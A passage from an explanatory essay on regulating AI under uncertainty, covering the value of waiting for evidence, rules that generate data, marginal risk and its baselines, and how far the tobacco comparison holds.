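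Delay matters because harm continues while researchers work. Suppose that p is 0.5, the rule would be useful for ten years, and a study will reveal the truth after one. These are the expected gains over the ten years, in millions of dollars:

| | Adopt now | Wait for the study |
|---|---|---|
| The government can repeal the rule or adopt it later | 58.5 | 54 |
| The government cannot repeal the rule | 45 | 54 |
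| The rule only works if the government adopts it now | 58.5 | 0 |

The first row favours acting and learning at the same time, if researchers can still find a comparison group once the rule is in force. The second row favours waiting, because an early mistake would last ten years. The last row could describe safety tests before a developer releases a model's weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded.

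Economists have studied such choices since the 1970s. *Metis AI* (2026) summarises work by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who showed that keeping a choice open has a value of its own when better information is coming, and by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who concluded that irreversible commitments need a higher threshold. People often use this reasoning to argue against early regulation, but it applies equally to releasing a dangerous model.

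Climate policy involves the same choice. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while early action is better if learning is slow and tipping points are close. With realistic figures for the climate, the fact that emissions are irreversible usually outweighs the benefit of waiting.

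The calculation is harder for AI, partly because using a technology also produces evidence about it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that learns about a technology both by deploying it and as time passes. Deployment risks spreading something dangerous that nobody can withdraw, while waiting delays the benefits. The paper studies a cap on deployment that changes as information arrives, which is a middle course between a ban and no rule.

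Evidence about AI also goes out of date. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models safety knowledge that loses value as capability advances, which can make it better to do the research later. But the model also includes the harm that occurs before the research is finished. A government gains little by waiting two years for a study that applies only to AI systems companies have since replaced.

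### Rules that produce evidence

A rule can be worth adopting for what it reveals. Return to p = 0.15, where the rule loses $0.75 million a year on average. Suppose that the rule requires companies to report data that will show within a year whether it works, and that nobody could find out otherwise. Over ten years, the expected gain is

−0.75 + 9 × 1.8 = $15.45 million

Under these conditions the rule is worth trying if p is above about 0.024, rather than 0.2. The calculation assumes that the government will repeal the rule if it proves useless. If the government would never repeal it, the threshold goes back to 0.2, so an expiry date or a compulsory review can be as important as the reporting duty.

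This is close to what Casper and colleagues propose. They list 15 goals for process regulation, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, reports on how people use a model after its release, and protection for whistleblowers. They consider the burden light because major developers have already promised to do the most demanding items voluntarily. But a law also adds less if developers would do the work anyway. Its main benefits would be making the results public and holding companies to their promises, which the AI Safety Index recorded them sometimes weakening.

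Thierer's objection is strongest here, because the $15.45 million depends on getting data that show whether the rule works. If companies report incidents but not exposure, or if counting starts only when the law takes effect, the government could pay $3 million a year and still not find out. His narrower system would cost less, but detecting an effect would take longer because critical incidents are rare. Collecting detailed reports, with usage figures, from a random sample of companies might teach the government more for less money.

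### Marginal risk

The expected loss in the example should include only harm that a rule could change. If scammers used an AI model in 1,000 frauds last year but would have committed 900 of them with other tools, removing the model would have prevented 100. Kapoor and colleagues call such an addition marginal risk, and define it for open models (those whose weights anyone can download) as the risk they add beyond closed models or older technology. In the notation for interventions, it is

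P(harm | do(release)) − P(harm | do(no release))

The figure of 1,000 comes from an incident database, so it is observational and does not measure marginal risk, which is the effect of an intervention. A model that explains how to grow a virus may add little risk if the same explanation is on Wikipedia, which is why the biology trials gave their control groups internet access.

Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for estimating marginal risk: identify the threat, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, consider how easily new defences could reduce it, and state the assumptions. When they checked seven studies of the misuse of open models, six had left out or only partly completed some steps. They judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities but considerable for fake sexual images of real people.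 Their judgement about software vulnerabilities dates from February 2024 and may no longer hold. Bengio and colleagues report a later competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers focus on marginal risk, which keeps them from blaming AI for harms that would have happened anyway. But the size of the marginal risk depends on the baseline, and *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers do not consistently say whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available. If each of 20 successive models adds 5% to the risk that existed just before its release, each may look acceptable even though total risk grows by 165%. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario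 and recommends setting a fixed limit on tolerable risk in advance.

Some developers also use their competitors as the baseline. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that the safety policies of at least six companies refer to this comparison, explicitly or implicitly. A company might then weaken its safeguards because a rival's similar model has weaker ones. Williams and colleagues object that some harms, such as bad health advice, grow with the number of people using unsafe models. They doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

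A reply to the forum post *marginal risk is bs* uses deliberately extreme numbers to illustrate another difficulty. In its example, three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and the first to build it has only a 10% chance of making it safe. The chance of disaster is about 89% with three developers and 86% with two. Each developer can truthfully say that it adds only about three percentage points, although the three together create the entire 89% risk.

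Both figures are correct, but they describe different interventions. A company deciding whether to stop on its own changes the risk by three points. A government that can bind all three companies should compare the risk if they all comply with the risk if none does. So a low marginal risk for each company is not a reason to leave the whole industry unregulated.

Marginal risk is also hard to apply when there is no baseline without AI to compare against. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that scenarios in which people lose control of AI have no such baseline. In those scenarios, the marginal risk is the whole risk.

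### How good is the tobacco comparison?

Casper and colleagues argue that industries have often used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, and tobacco is their best-known example. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on smoking "unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues print this beside a similar passage from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed SB 1047.

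By 1965 the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer was already strong. Richard Doll and Bradford Hill had published their famous study of the two in 1950, as *When “facts” are not facts* recounts, and Cornfield had shown in 1959 how implausibly strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain the link. Researchers had data on the deaths of large numbers of smokers and non-smokers. Nobody has such data on pandemics that terrorists started with the help of AI, because none is known to have happened. Someone who says that evidence is lacking may therefore be telling the truth about these pandemics, even though the same claim about smoking may have been an attempt to delay regulation.

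AI companies also behave differently from tobacco companies. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, compares the two but acknowledges that some leaders of AI companies warn about the dangers themselves. She also mentions the cynical view that they do so to persuade governments that only they can solve the problem. Bommasani and colleagues use tobacco as a case study but say they are not attributing the same motives to AI companies.

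Casper and colleagues also report that five of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 article had unlisted ties to AI businesses. A note later added to the article states that several of them had unlisted affiliations. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties do not show that the argument is wrong.

The comparison with tobacco works better for harms that are already happening and that companies hold the data on. Bommasani and colleagues describe how the suppression of independent research on tobacco left consumers less informed and weakened states' efforts to protect them. Only AI companies can see most of the conversations in which chatbots respond to suicidal users, so outsiders depend on what the companies choose to publish. This is a good argument for disclosure and for giving independent researchers access to the data, but a much weaker one for any particular restriction on models,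 because evidence that a product does harm does not show which rule would reduce that harm.

The ozone layer is a closer parallel for catastrophes that have not happened. Scientists predicted the damage before anyone detected it, and the prediction prompted them to look. Bommasani and colleagues note that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know it would cause extensive harm. But those predictions drew on well-tested chemistry and physics. AI has no comparable theory, and according to Bengio and colleagues, developers cannot always predict how a new model will behave. Predictions about AI are still evidence, but they justify less confidence.

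In the example with p = 0.15, a government that can get an answer within a year does slightly better by waiting than by adopting the rule at once, but only if somebody carries out the study. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped the company cast doubt on the dangers of smoking, therefore went too far when he later wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay".
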